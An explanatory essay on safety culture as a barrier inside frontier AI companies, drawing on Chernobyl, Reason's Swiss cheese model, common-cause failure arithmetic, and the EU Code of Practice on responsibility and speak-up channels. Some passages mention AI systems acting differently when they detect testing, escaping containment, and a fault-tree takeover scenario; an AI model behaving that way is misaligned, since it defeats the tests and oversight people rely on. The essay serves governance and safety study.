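# Safety culture inside AI companies as a barrier to dangerous capabilities

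## What safety culture means and why it matters inside AI companies

Safety culture consists of the shared values, habits and incentives that determine how an organisation's members deal with danger in practice. It shows most clearly when safety requires a sacrifice, such as when a technician has to admit a mistake or a manager has to delay a project over one odd test result. The term comes from nuclear power, and airlines, railways and hospitals have since adopted it. Since about 2023, some AI researchers have argued that the companies building the most capable AI models need a safety culture too.

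People who study accidents use "barrier" to mean anything that can stop a hazard from becoming harm, such as an automatic shutdown, a safety law or a second signature on a form. Safety culture is also a barrier, but an unusual one, because the people who share it also build, test and repair the other barriers. A weak culture can therefore cause several barriers to fail at once, which engineers call common-cause failure.

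### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. That August, Soviet scientists and engineers came to Vienna to explain the accident to experts gathered by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They blamed the operating staff almost entirely and listed many rules the staff had broken. The agency's panel of outside specialists, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), found the explanation plausible and published a summary report in September, in which it introduced the phrase "safety culture".

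It left the meaning open. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG conceded that there was still no consensus on what the phrase meant. It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. The group predicted that everyone in the industry would read this description and answer, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could ask themselves.

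By then, Soviet investigators had produced new reports on the accident, and in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) INSAG shifted much of the emphasis from the operators' actions to the reactor's faults. Under the test conditions, the reactor's power tended to rise as its cooling water turned to steam, and the extra power then made more steam. A worse fault was that the emergency shutdown rods, when dropped from their fully raised position, at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Nobody knows for certain what started the final power surge, but INSAG judged that the rods had probably contributed decisively. Several of the operators' supposed violations, such as running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, also turned out not to have broken any rule.

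The operators still bore some of the blame after the revision. When they could not reach the power level the test plan required, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200 megawatts.

Soviet engineers had designed a plant that fell well short of the standards of its own day, and Soviet authorities had approved it. INSAG therefore found a deficient safety culture throughout the country's nuclear design, operating and regulatory organisations, whereas a reader of the 1986 account would have looked for it mainly in the control room. The later account is more useful for judging an AI company because it examines the habits of designers and executives as closely as those of operators.

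### The parts of a good safety culture

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the British psychologist James Reason (1997) objected that the nuclear definition described an ideal without giving a way to reach it. He thought adults' values were nearly impossible to change directly. Practices are easier to change, and people who work a certain way for long enough tend to start thinking that way. So he divided safety culture into four parts that managers can build: a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture. When all four work, the people running a system know its actual state.

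In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. The US space agency NASA runs a reporting scheme for American aviation. A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and sends NASA a written report within ten days normally avoids both a fine and a licence suspension, so long as there was no crime or accident and the pilot's recent record is clean. NASA's staff, who have no power to punish anybody, remove the pilot's name and destroy the original report. They received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. The equivalent in an AI company is a speak-up channel, which lets staff report a safety concern to someone inside or outside the company.

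Few people will use a reporting channel if they expect to suffer for it. In a just culture they can report honest mistakes without punishment, while reckless conduct still brings sanctions. British Airways told its flight crews that it would consider disciplining someone over a reported incident only in the rare cases where the employee had taken risks that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training would have taken. Reason did not want a blanket amnesty, because he argued that front-line staff know who the habitual rule-benders are and lose faith in a system that lets them carry on. He guessed that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame. It is hard to agree beforehand which acts do deserve it, but Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called this agreement an essential early step, since reporting depends on it.

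A flexible culture lets authority move to whoever knows most when pressure rises, and move back afterwards. Researchers from Berkeley observed this on a US Navy aircraft carrier. On quiet days, rank settled everything. When about 70 of the ship's 90 aircraft were in the air, senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and guided lieutenants, and nobody insisted on formality. An AI company faces a similar problem when an engineer notices trouble in a training run at three in the morning. Someone available at that hour needs stop authority, the recognised power to halt training, internal use or release.

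The last part is a learning culture, which is the willingness to draw the right conclusions from this information and act on them. Reason considered it the easiest part to set up and the hardest to make work, because organisations tend to stall when they have to act. Before the Chernobyl accident, for example, engineers discovered the fault in the shutdown rods in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with the same type of reactor that it intended to limit how far operators could raise the rods. It never did so, and INSAG concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten.

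Reason acknowledged that a company can have all four parts and still have no safety culture, just as a pile of components is not an engine. He suggested asking which board members are responsible for the risk of a major accident, and whether staff see a safety job as a good career move or as a post for people whose careers are over. He added that anyone convinced that their organisation has a good safety culture is almost certainly wrong.

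Reason's evidence that culture makes a difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In 1995, passengers on the world's most dangerous airlines faced 42 times the risk of those on the safest, although the airlines flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture, but he reached that conclusion by elimination and granted that money and national circumstances also play a part. The British Airways figures are closer to a test. Incident reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number that the airline rated as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. This is the pattern one would hope to see, but it comes from a single airline, with no other for comparison.

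### Culture, climate and written rules

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of safety culture. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* reports more than 51 competing definitions. The distinction between safety culture and safety climate matters in practice, though much of the literature blurs it. Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how safety is treated at work, and it serves as a measurable sign of the underlying culture. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, the researcher Dov Zohar first defined safety climate when managers tended to blame accidents on careless workers. Zohar's surveys turned attention to what management was doing.

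A survey records people's perceptions on the day they fill it in. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a widely used hospital survey, acknowledges that surveys generally cannot capture respondents' behaviour, values or competence. Staff at a company that has never had to give up anything for safety may sincerely report that management takes safety seriously. Their answers are useful, but they concern a commitment that is still untested.

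Written rules are even further from safety culture itself. The organisational theorist Edgar Schein distinguished three levels of culture, a scheme the US National Academies used in examining an aviation safety office. The surface level is what people can see, such as office design, or who gets promoted and for what. The second is the values an organisation professes, including its mission statement and written policies. The deepest is the assumptions its members really share about how the organisation gets through difficulties. These levels can conflict. INSAG found that Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them. INSAG had also warned in its 1991 report that following good procedures mechanically is not enough.

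### Why it matters inside AI companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The main worry about these models is dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks unaided. Leading developers have responded by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which set rules for testing models for these capabilities and for the protections each level of capability requires. The levels that trigger stronger protections, or a halt, are called capability thresholds.

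In Schein's terms, a safety framework is a professed value. Even if the framework is excellent, somebody still has to decide how hard to push a model in testing, and what to do when a result falls just short of a threshold two weeks before a launch. The protections often take noticeable computing power, time or money, or make the model less useful. A team under pressure can follow the wording of a framework while defeating its purpose, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from following it in good faith.

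Unlike a faulty car, which harms few people before it leaves the factory, an AI model can be dangerous while it is still in training. It can also be dangerous during internal deployment, when the company that built it uses it in-house, often before any public release. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a small accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying up the code, somebody reversed the sign of the reward, the score that tells a model in training which outputs to favour. The model spent the night learning to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The accident caused no harm, but a model skilled at breaking into computer systems could do harm if left unwatched overnight, and a leaked model is easy to copy and practically impossible to recall.

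Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that new abilities can appear during training without warning, so a model may gain a dangerous one before anyone has thought to test for it. Customers and independent researchers usually get access to a model only at release, and regulators may see little of it before then. Until release, the company's own employees are best placed to notice that something is wrong. Whether they look for problems and report them, and whether anyone then acts, depends heavily on the company's culture.

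### How the idea entered AI safety

Hendrycks and colleagues list organisational failure as a separate source of AI catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. They mainly argue that terrible accidents happen even without competition. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which had no rival firm, released anthrax spores through poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people. They make the same point with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The argument is a little too simple, because an organisation can be under pressure to hurry even without a competitor. INSAG wrote of the "inevitable pressures to meet production goals" in nuclear power and found that the Soviet Union had no regulator strong enough to withstand them.

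They want staff at AI companies to treat safety as a goal of the work rather than a constraint on it, to keep questioning whether a system is safe, and to think about it as an attacker would. Their concrete proposals include a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, and perhaps 30 per cent of research scientists working on safety. They see culture as one of several layers of protection, borrowing Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which imperfect defences are stacked one behind another.

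They also tell a story about an invented company that has some of this on paper. Its chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy regulators, warns that the next model could make hacking much easier. The other executives reply that competitors do less. The company releases the model, a criminal nearly breaks into a bank with it, and the company fixes only that flaw. When the officer objects to the next model, the chief executive says things turned out fine last time. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. The officer resigns, bound by an agreement not to criticise the company, and the public never hears of the dispute.

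In the same paper's chapter on competition, Hendrycks and colleagues write that many employees of AI companies sincerely care about safety, but "these values do not stand a chance" against the pressure to keep up with rivals. If that were strictly true, their later advice on culture would have little point. The advice makes sense only if companies keep some freedom to choose despite that pressure, and how much freedom a company has is among the most important things to find out about it.

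David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* addresses the practical side of safety culture. He argues that audits and standards help people who care about safety but become box-ticking where people don't, as they did when car makers cheated on emissions tests. Most of the preprint discusses why AI is a hard case for safety culture.

People in a safety culture usually agree on what the dangers are, but people in AI do not. Workers in other industries learn caution by working close to a hazard, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible. Older industries maintain safety habits with checklists and drills, which suit known, present dangers better than the ones AI researchers worry about. AI companies also took some norms from academia, where openness is prized and few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and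 others from start-ups that wanted to "move fast and break things". Cultures are hard to change once established, and Manheim adds that the companies were not hiring people who cared about safety culture. In his view, they also did not put safety ahead of profit the way airlines and nuclear operators must.

These obstacles are not equally serious. The rarity of accidents is an old problem. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) contrasts miners, who can see what might kill them, with nuclear plant staff, who sit far from the process they control and may go a whole career without a serious accident, so they can easily forget to be afraid. It recommends collecting and circulating information about near misses, which aviation has done for decades. The shortage of routines also looks less severe than it did, because the tests that frontier safety frameworks require can become a routine, although,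 as with any routine, people may end up performing them mechanically.

Disagreement about the risks is harder to overcome than the rarity of accidents, because incident reporting, the remedy for rarity, depends on agreement. In a Swedish study that Reason cites, an incident-reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce accidents. After participants in a follow-up study learned to recognise critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56 per cent, though accidents were as frequent as before. Reason took this to mean that people must be clear about what counts as an incident. AI staff often lack this clarity. If a model behaves better whenever it appears to detect that it is being tested, one researcher may see a near miss that should be reported to the board, while another sees only an interesting finding for a blog post.

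Manheim suggests that companies deliberately look for future risks, through formal risk analysis and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and bring in auditors. He expects audits to do the most good in companies that already take safety seriously. In other companies, audits might at least make it common knowledge that safety is not taken seriously. Wider institutional interest followed. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a series of workshops held in the summer of 2024, including a session on organisational culture.

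## How safety culture works alongside the other barriers

Suppose a frontier developer plans to train a model that may be able to break into computer networks on its own. About seven barriers stand between that plan and a real attack. The table lists them roughly in the order they act, with an example of how a weak safety culture could defeat each one.

| Barrier | What it can do | How a weak culture could defeat it |
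|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to train | Avoid or delay the dangerous capability | Nobody raises the danger until the company has paid for the training run |
| Testing | Reveal the capability before anyone relies on the model | Testers stop early or explain away a worrying result |
| Technical safeguards | Block harmful requests and keep thieves from copying the model | Engineers leave a known gap open because fixing it would delay the launch |
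| Internal review | Let people outside the project refuse approval | Reviewers get the file the day before launch and know which answer managers want |
| The board | Overrule the chief executive | Executives pass on only good news |
| Outside evaluators | Check the company's claims | The company gives them too little time or access |
| Law and liability | Punish carelessness, and so discourage it | Staff conceal incidents or follow only the letter of the rules |

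The barriers don't always apply in this order. A company can deploy a model internally after it has passed only the first few, so an accident inside the company may never reach the later ones. Courts mostly act after harm, but a company that expects to pay for an accident may change its behavior as early as when it decides what to train. The company runs the first five barriers and others run the last two, although outside evaluators usually need the company's permission to examine a model before release.

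### Reason's Swiss cheese model

James Reason, the psychologist who divided safety culture into four parts, also produced the best-known picture of a series of barriers. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987, when Reason was struggling with a book on human error. The nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

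In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. A hazard that gets through one slice normally stops at the next. The holes open, close and move all the time, and harm follows only when holes in every slice briefly line up.

Some holes in the barriers come from what Reason called active failures, which are usually short-lived slips, mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create, often years earlier and sometimes through sensible decisions. If an engineer at an AI company runs the wrong version of a test, that is an active failure. An old decision to put the testers under the product manager is a latent condition, and it may do no harm until a launch is running late. Active failures are hard to predict in detail, but a company can look for latent conditions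 and remove them before they do harm.

The Swiss cheese model is easy to remember but also easy to misread. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gave a quiz to people working on health-care quality and analysed the answers of 85 who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make the system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole, but only 32 per cent chose adding a slice. Only 31 per cent recognised that an active error is one of the holes. These were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so other users may well do worse. A board member who hears about "layers of defence" should ask what the layers are and where the holes might be.

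### The two roles of culture

Safety culture stops some hazards directly, when somebody speaks up or declines to proceed. A famous example of one person doing this comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when US warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and some of its crew had fainted from the heat. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

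Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to luck, and they are surely right. A company can't ensure that someone like Arkhipov is present at every dangerous moment, but it can make objecting so routine that whoever is present will do it. For instance, a junior researcher would refuse to start a training run until someone had checked that the model has no internet access.

Culture also affects how well the other barriers work, a role that is less visible but probably matters more. Barriers are varied and scattered across an organisation, so Reason argued that only something equally widespread could weaken them all, and that culture was the most likely candidate. He described how this can happen. People make more mistakes and break more rules when they sense that production comes first. Managers who don't appreciate the dangers create longer-lasting holes in the barriers, for example by providing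 poor equipment or neglecting emergency training.

The third way, which he thought the most insidious, is that people find a hole and leave it open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not putting the books first, but said "there was always something else more pressing".

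People can also respond to bad news by changing the barrier that revealed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, which correctly found that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt its bond holdings. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. An AI company could do the same by revising a capability test after a model crosses a threshold, and its records would then show that the model had passed.

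People can weaken a barrier even when they work hard. Reason recounts that between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, British sailors polished the watertight doors of their warships until they were no longer watertight. Britain was not fighting any major power, steam had replaced sail, and officers needed work for idle crews. A gleaming ship was also the surest way to promotion. By meeting the standard that the navy rewarded, the sailors ruined a barrier that might have saved their lives.

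### Why barriers fail together

In the Swiss cheese model, adding enough slices makes an accident almost impossible only if the slices are independent, meaning that a hole in one doesn't make a hole in the next more likely. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised the model for assuming this. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care research, describes how the assumption fails in hospitals when hurry weakens several barriers at once. A technician mislabels an X-ray, a surgeon fails to notice, and staff rush through marking where to operate.

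If four barriers each fail in 10 per cent of cases, and their failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI company.

Now suppose the four barriers share a culture that is weak in 10 per cent of cases. When the culture is weak, each barrier fails 55 per cent of the time. Otherwise each fails 5 per cent of the time. A single barrier still fails in 10 per cent of cases on average, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10, so an auditor who measured the barriers one at a time would notice no difference. But the share of cases in which all four fail is now:

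0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0092

All four barriers then fail together in about 0.92 per cent of cases, some 92 times as often as if they were independent. Almost all of these failures occur where the culture is weak. If the weak cases are particular companies, all four barriers fail in about one in 11 cases at those companies, compared with about one in 160,000 at companies with a sound culture.

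The multiple is smaller if culture has a milder effect. If each barrier failed 28 per cent of the time under a weak culture and 8 per cent otherwise, the average would again be 10 per cent, and all four would fail together about 6.5 times as often as independent barriers. Whatever the figures, the barriers will fail together more often than independent ones as long as a weak culture makes every barrier more likely to fail.

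This changes the value of barriers that do not depend on the company. The next table uses the original figures and adds a fifth barrier.

| Barriers | Cases in which all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Four inside barriers that share a culture | 0.92% |
| The same four, plus a fifth inside barrier | 0.50% |
| The same four, plus an outside barrier that fails 50% of the time | 0.46% |
| The same four, plus an outside barrier that fails 10% of the time | 0.09% |

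The fifth inside barrier adds little protection. If the first four have all failed, the culture is almost certainly weak, and the fifth then fails 55 per cent of the time. An outside barrier that works half the time does slightly better, and a good one cuts the risk to a tenth. On these figures, a company with six inside barriers is worse protected than one with three inside barriers and a good outside evaluator.

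The outside barrier has to be independent in practice. The Nuclear Safety Committee in Moscow was separate from the Chernobyl plant and learned in January 1986 of the test planned for that April, but did nothing to stop it. Reason quotes Medvedev, a leading Soviet nuclear engineer, who explained that for 35 years people had not told each other about accidents at nuclear power stations, so nobody could learn from them. The committee belonged to the same secretive industry as the plant. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI developer, or recruits mainly from it, could likewise share that developer's blind spots.

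The example also helps in judging a company from outside. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the culture is weak is 10 per cent. After one barrier fails, that chance rises to 55 per cent, and the chance that the next barrier will fail rises from 10 per cent to almost a third. After two failures, the chance that the culture is weak is 93 per cent. A small breach that hurt nobody therefore deserves a serious investigation, because its cause may also have weakened barriers that no hazard has reached yet.

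### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers use a formal method called a fault tree to work out how failures combine. The tree has the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The nuclear industry has used fault trees for decades. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, analysts use them to find the critical combinations of failures and estimate their probability.

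*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree are six conditions that must all hold: such a system is possible, somebody builds the first version, containment fails, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Blocking any one of these conditions therefore prevents the catastrophe.

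This tree has no box for safety culture. Human and organisational barriers enter mainly as interventions that act on the boxes. Review boards could stop risky projects, steer funding away from them or require containment. Another intervention is to encourage safety research, partly by "cultivating norms of responsibility" among researchers, which is the closest the model comes to safety culture. Barrett and Baum expected such encouragement to be easier to arrange than a review board but sometimes less effective, since it can lack institutional clout.

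In Barrett and Baum's tree diagram, encouraging safety acts on 30 separate points of failure, perhaps with a different strength at each. These include making no attempt at safety, relying on a mistaken theory and carrying out a sound theory badly. Because one influence affects all 30, it could easily produce common-cause failure. However, the diagram has no arrow from researchers' norms to the review boards or to containment, so it leaves out the possibility that a weak culture disables those too. Barrett and Baum meant their arrows as illustrations and did not claim to have drawn them all, so anyone adapting the tree to a real company should add the missing ones.

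They gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. A decade later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still describes work on AI catastrophe as difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds or prioritizing protections. For now, a fault tree can help a company look for causes that its barriers share, but it can't reliably estimate the overall risk.

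### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

All of this assumes that better barriers and a better culture can prevent accidents, but the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that they always can. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

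Perrow thought two properties made a system dangerous: interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine into an accident, which he called "normal" because it was inevitable. He warned that extra barriers could make matters worse by adding complexity.

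Past failures provide good evidence for that warning. On the space shuttle Challenger, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and so did its back-up. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the first ring's failure led to the second's. Confidence in the back-up had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. A barrier can also cause harm by itself. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to a popular security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

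Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that did hazardous work with very few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Reason, their most important distinguishing feature was a shared preoccupation with failure. Their staff expected to make errors, rehearsed familiar emergencies and tried to imagine new ones. When something small broke, they looked for a wider fault in the system. The researchers concluded that the right behaviour and attitudes could prevent even the accidents that Perrow called normal.

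Perrow maintained in his reply that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009).

Accident records can't easily settle the matter, since a long run without disaster may be due to good practice or luck. Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' complexity from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

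The high-reliability researchers studied systems with more room for error than they supposed. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers they studied were operating in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) concludes that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The researchers also picked organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show whether accident-prone organisations had the same habits.

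The most useful part of this dispute for an AI company is Leveson's point that engineers usually have some control over how tightly coupled a system is. A company that waits two weeks after testing before first using a model internally gives its staff time to object, whereas even vigilant staff have little chance to do so if it starts using the model the same night. The habits of a high-reliability organisation may also be harder to build in AI. Researchers found that these organisations had, among other features, stable technical processes, while AI companies replace their models and tools every few months.

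### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues draw on high-reliability research but don't think a company can add culture as a component. They argue that safety emerges from the whole system, including its people, machines, incentives and rules. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, so a company could inspect each of its barriers, find nothing wrong and still be unsafe. Kroll and colleagues consider the Swiss cheese model outdated because it treats failure as random.

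They also repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system ready to be installed. In their account, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on the organisation having already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. NASA launched Challenger in the cold even though a few engineers had repeatedly warned against it.

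Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate has had little effect when the advocate did not hold the dissenting view or when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality.

The same argument applies when a company counts a person as a barrier. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a person in its path and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor back-ups for automation, because anyone who isn't actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of what is happening. An AI company that relies on one employee to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day therefore has a weaker barrier than it appears to have.

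The argument that nobody can install a culture is persuasive, but its own best example shows that a company can deliberately build parts of one. Large internet companies practise site reliability engineering, in which managers agree beforehand how much failure a service may have. If the service exceeds that amount, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the cost. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a formal review. This fits Reason's view that practices can change first and beliefs later.

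Kroll and colleagues credit this discipline's success largely to engineers who campaigned for leaders to commit in advance. Outages lose these companies money and damage their reputations, which must have made leaders easier to persuade. Kroll and colleagues expect that only outside forces such as regulation can bind a company when safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests.

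### What survives of the barrier picture

Some of the criticism applies more to the famous drawing than to Reason's thinking. Larouzee and Le Coze note that his critics concentrated on the simplified version he published for doctors in 2000. In the early 1990s, after studying accidents such as Challenger, he added a direct path from managers' decisions to the condition of the barriers. His 1998 argument about culture also contradicts the idea that holes line up purely by chance. He readily admitted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense.

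The list of barriers is still useful because a manager or regulator can go through it and ask who could stop a dangerous model at each point and what that person would need to succeed. But multiplying the barriers' failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently. A company with five barriers that each work 90 per cent of the time would need to show this before claiming that the chance of disaster is one in 100,000.

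The list can also mislead an investigator. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will look for a broken or missing barrier, and may overlook two working barriers that interfered with each other. Culture also fits poorly as a separate barrier. Except when somebody steps in directly, it acts by strengthening or weakening the other barriers, and incentives and management decisions shape it in turn.

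The choice of what to train, the first barrier on the list, deserves more attention than it gets in the Swiss cheese model. Leveson and colleagues rank back-ups and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. They think that removing the hazard, or making it much less likely, usually works better and costs less. For an AI company, that means not creating a dangerous capability that it would then have to contain. But the company decides what to train early and in private, before evaluators or courts have anything to examine, so its culture gets the least outside help with this choice.

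## Setting up responsibility, reporting and the power to stop work

A company that wants its staff to question what it trains has to make somebody responsible for listening and give somebody the power to say no. A sensible order is for managers to assign responsibility for the dangers, fund the work on them, open channels for speaking up, protect the people who use those channels, and then grant the authority to stop work. Assigning responsibility comes before opening a hotline, even though a hotline is cheap, because nobody will reliably read the reports unless that is their job. Protection comes before the authority to stop work because an engineer who expects trouble for halting a training run will probably let it continue.

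The standard here is Commitment 8 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part online. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The drafters assumed the safety and security part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

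### Assigning responsibility

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs.

| Job | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product, and the managers under them |
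| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Under the Code, the risk belongs to people who decide what the company builds, such as the head of research, rather than to the head of safety. If a safety department owned it, researchers could treat the danger as somebody else's problem.

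The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person judging whether a test result is worrying could miss their own launch date by deciding that it is.

The Code presumes that a company with these arrangements has met Measure 8.1, but companies can meet it in other ways. Smaller firms can give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and their boards can review the risk process periodically instead of relying on an internal audit department.

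OpenAI's public documents show how much a company can leave vague. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to explain how OpenAI follows the Code, assigns oversight "for EU purposes" to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. For more detail, it refers readers to an appendix of an older document, which covers the chief executive, an advisory group and a board committee. Neither passage names anyone to provide assurance, although the newer one mentions legal and compliance reviews. It is also unclear how the directors of an Irish subsidiary would stop a training run in the United States.

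A manager can do better with a single page that lists each major danger, such as a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and names one person for each of the four jobs. The manager then asks those people whether they knew the job was theirs.

### Funding the work

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's board and senior executives oversee the resources for everyone with one of these jobs. The Code lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. A company can easily neglect the last two. A well-paid testing team can do little if a training run is using all the chips, and its results mean less if nobody told the team that researchers had changed the model.

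The board's role matters because executives who are behind schedule may otherwise control the budget of the testers slowing them down. One remedy is to fix the testers' computing allowance for the year and let only the board committee cut it.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) uses cases at Meta, Google and Twitter to describe what tends to happen without such protection. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and at first gives their work priority, but then executives lose interest and funding runs out. When some of the staff speak out, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

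It can also be hard for outsiders to tell what a reorganisation has changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over the group that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. The names of the team's members and its budget, from before and after the change, would settle most of the question.

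### Opening speak-up channels

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture", and the drafters gave seven examples of what indicates one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about severe risks.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to do it without bias.
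- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal channels, and managers act appropriately on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

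These are only examples, and a company could claim several of them just by sending an email. The fifth is harder to fake because it requires staff to trust the channel and managers to act on what they learn.

Employees need at least two ways to raise a concern inside the company. They would ordinarily go to their manager, but they should also be able to go straight to the executive who monitors risk or to the board committee, since the manager may be the problem. They should also be able to report concerns outside the company. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was limited, and they recommended that the EU's AI Office open a dedicated channel that allows anonymous communication.

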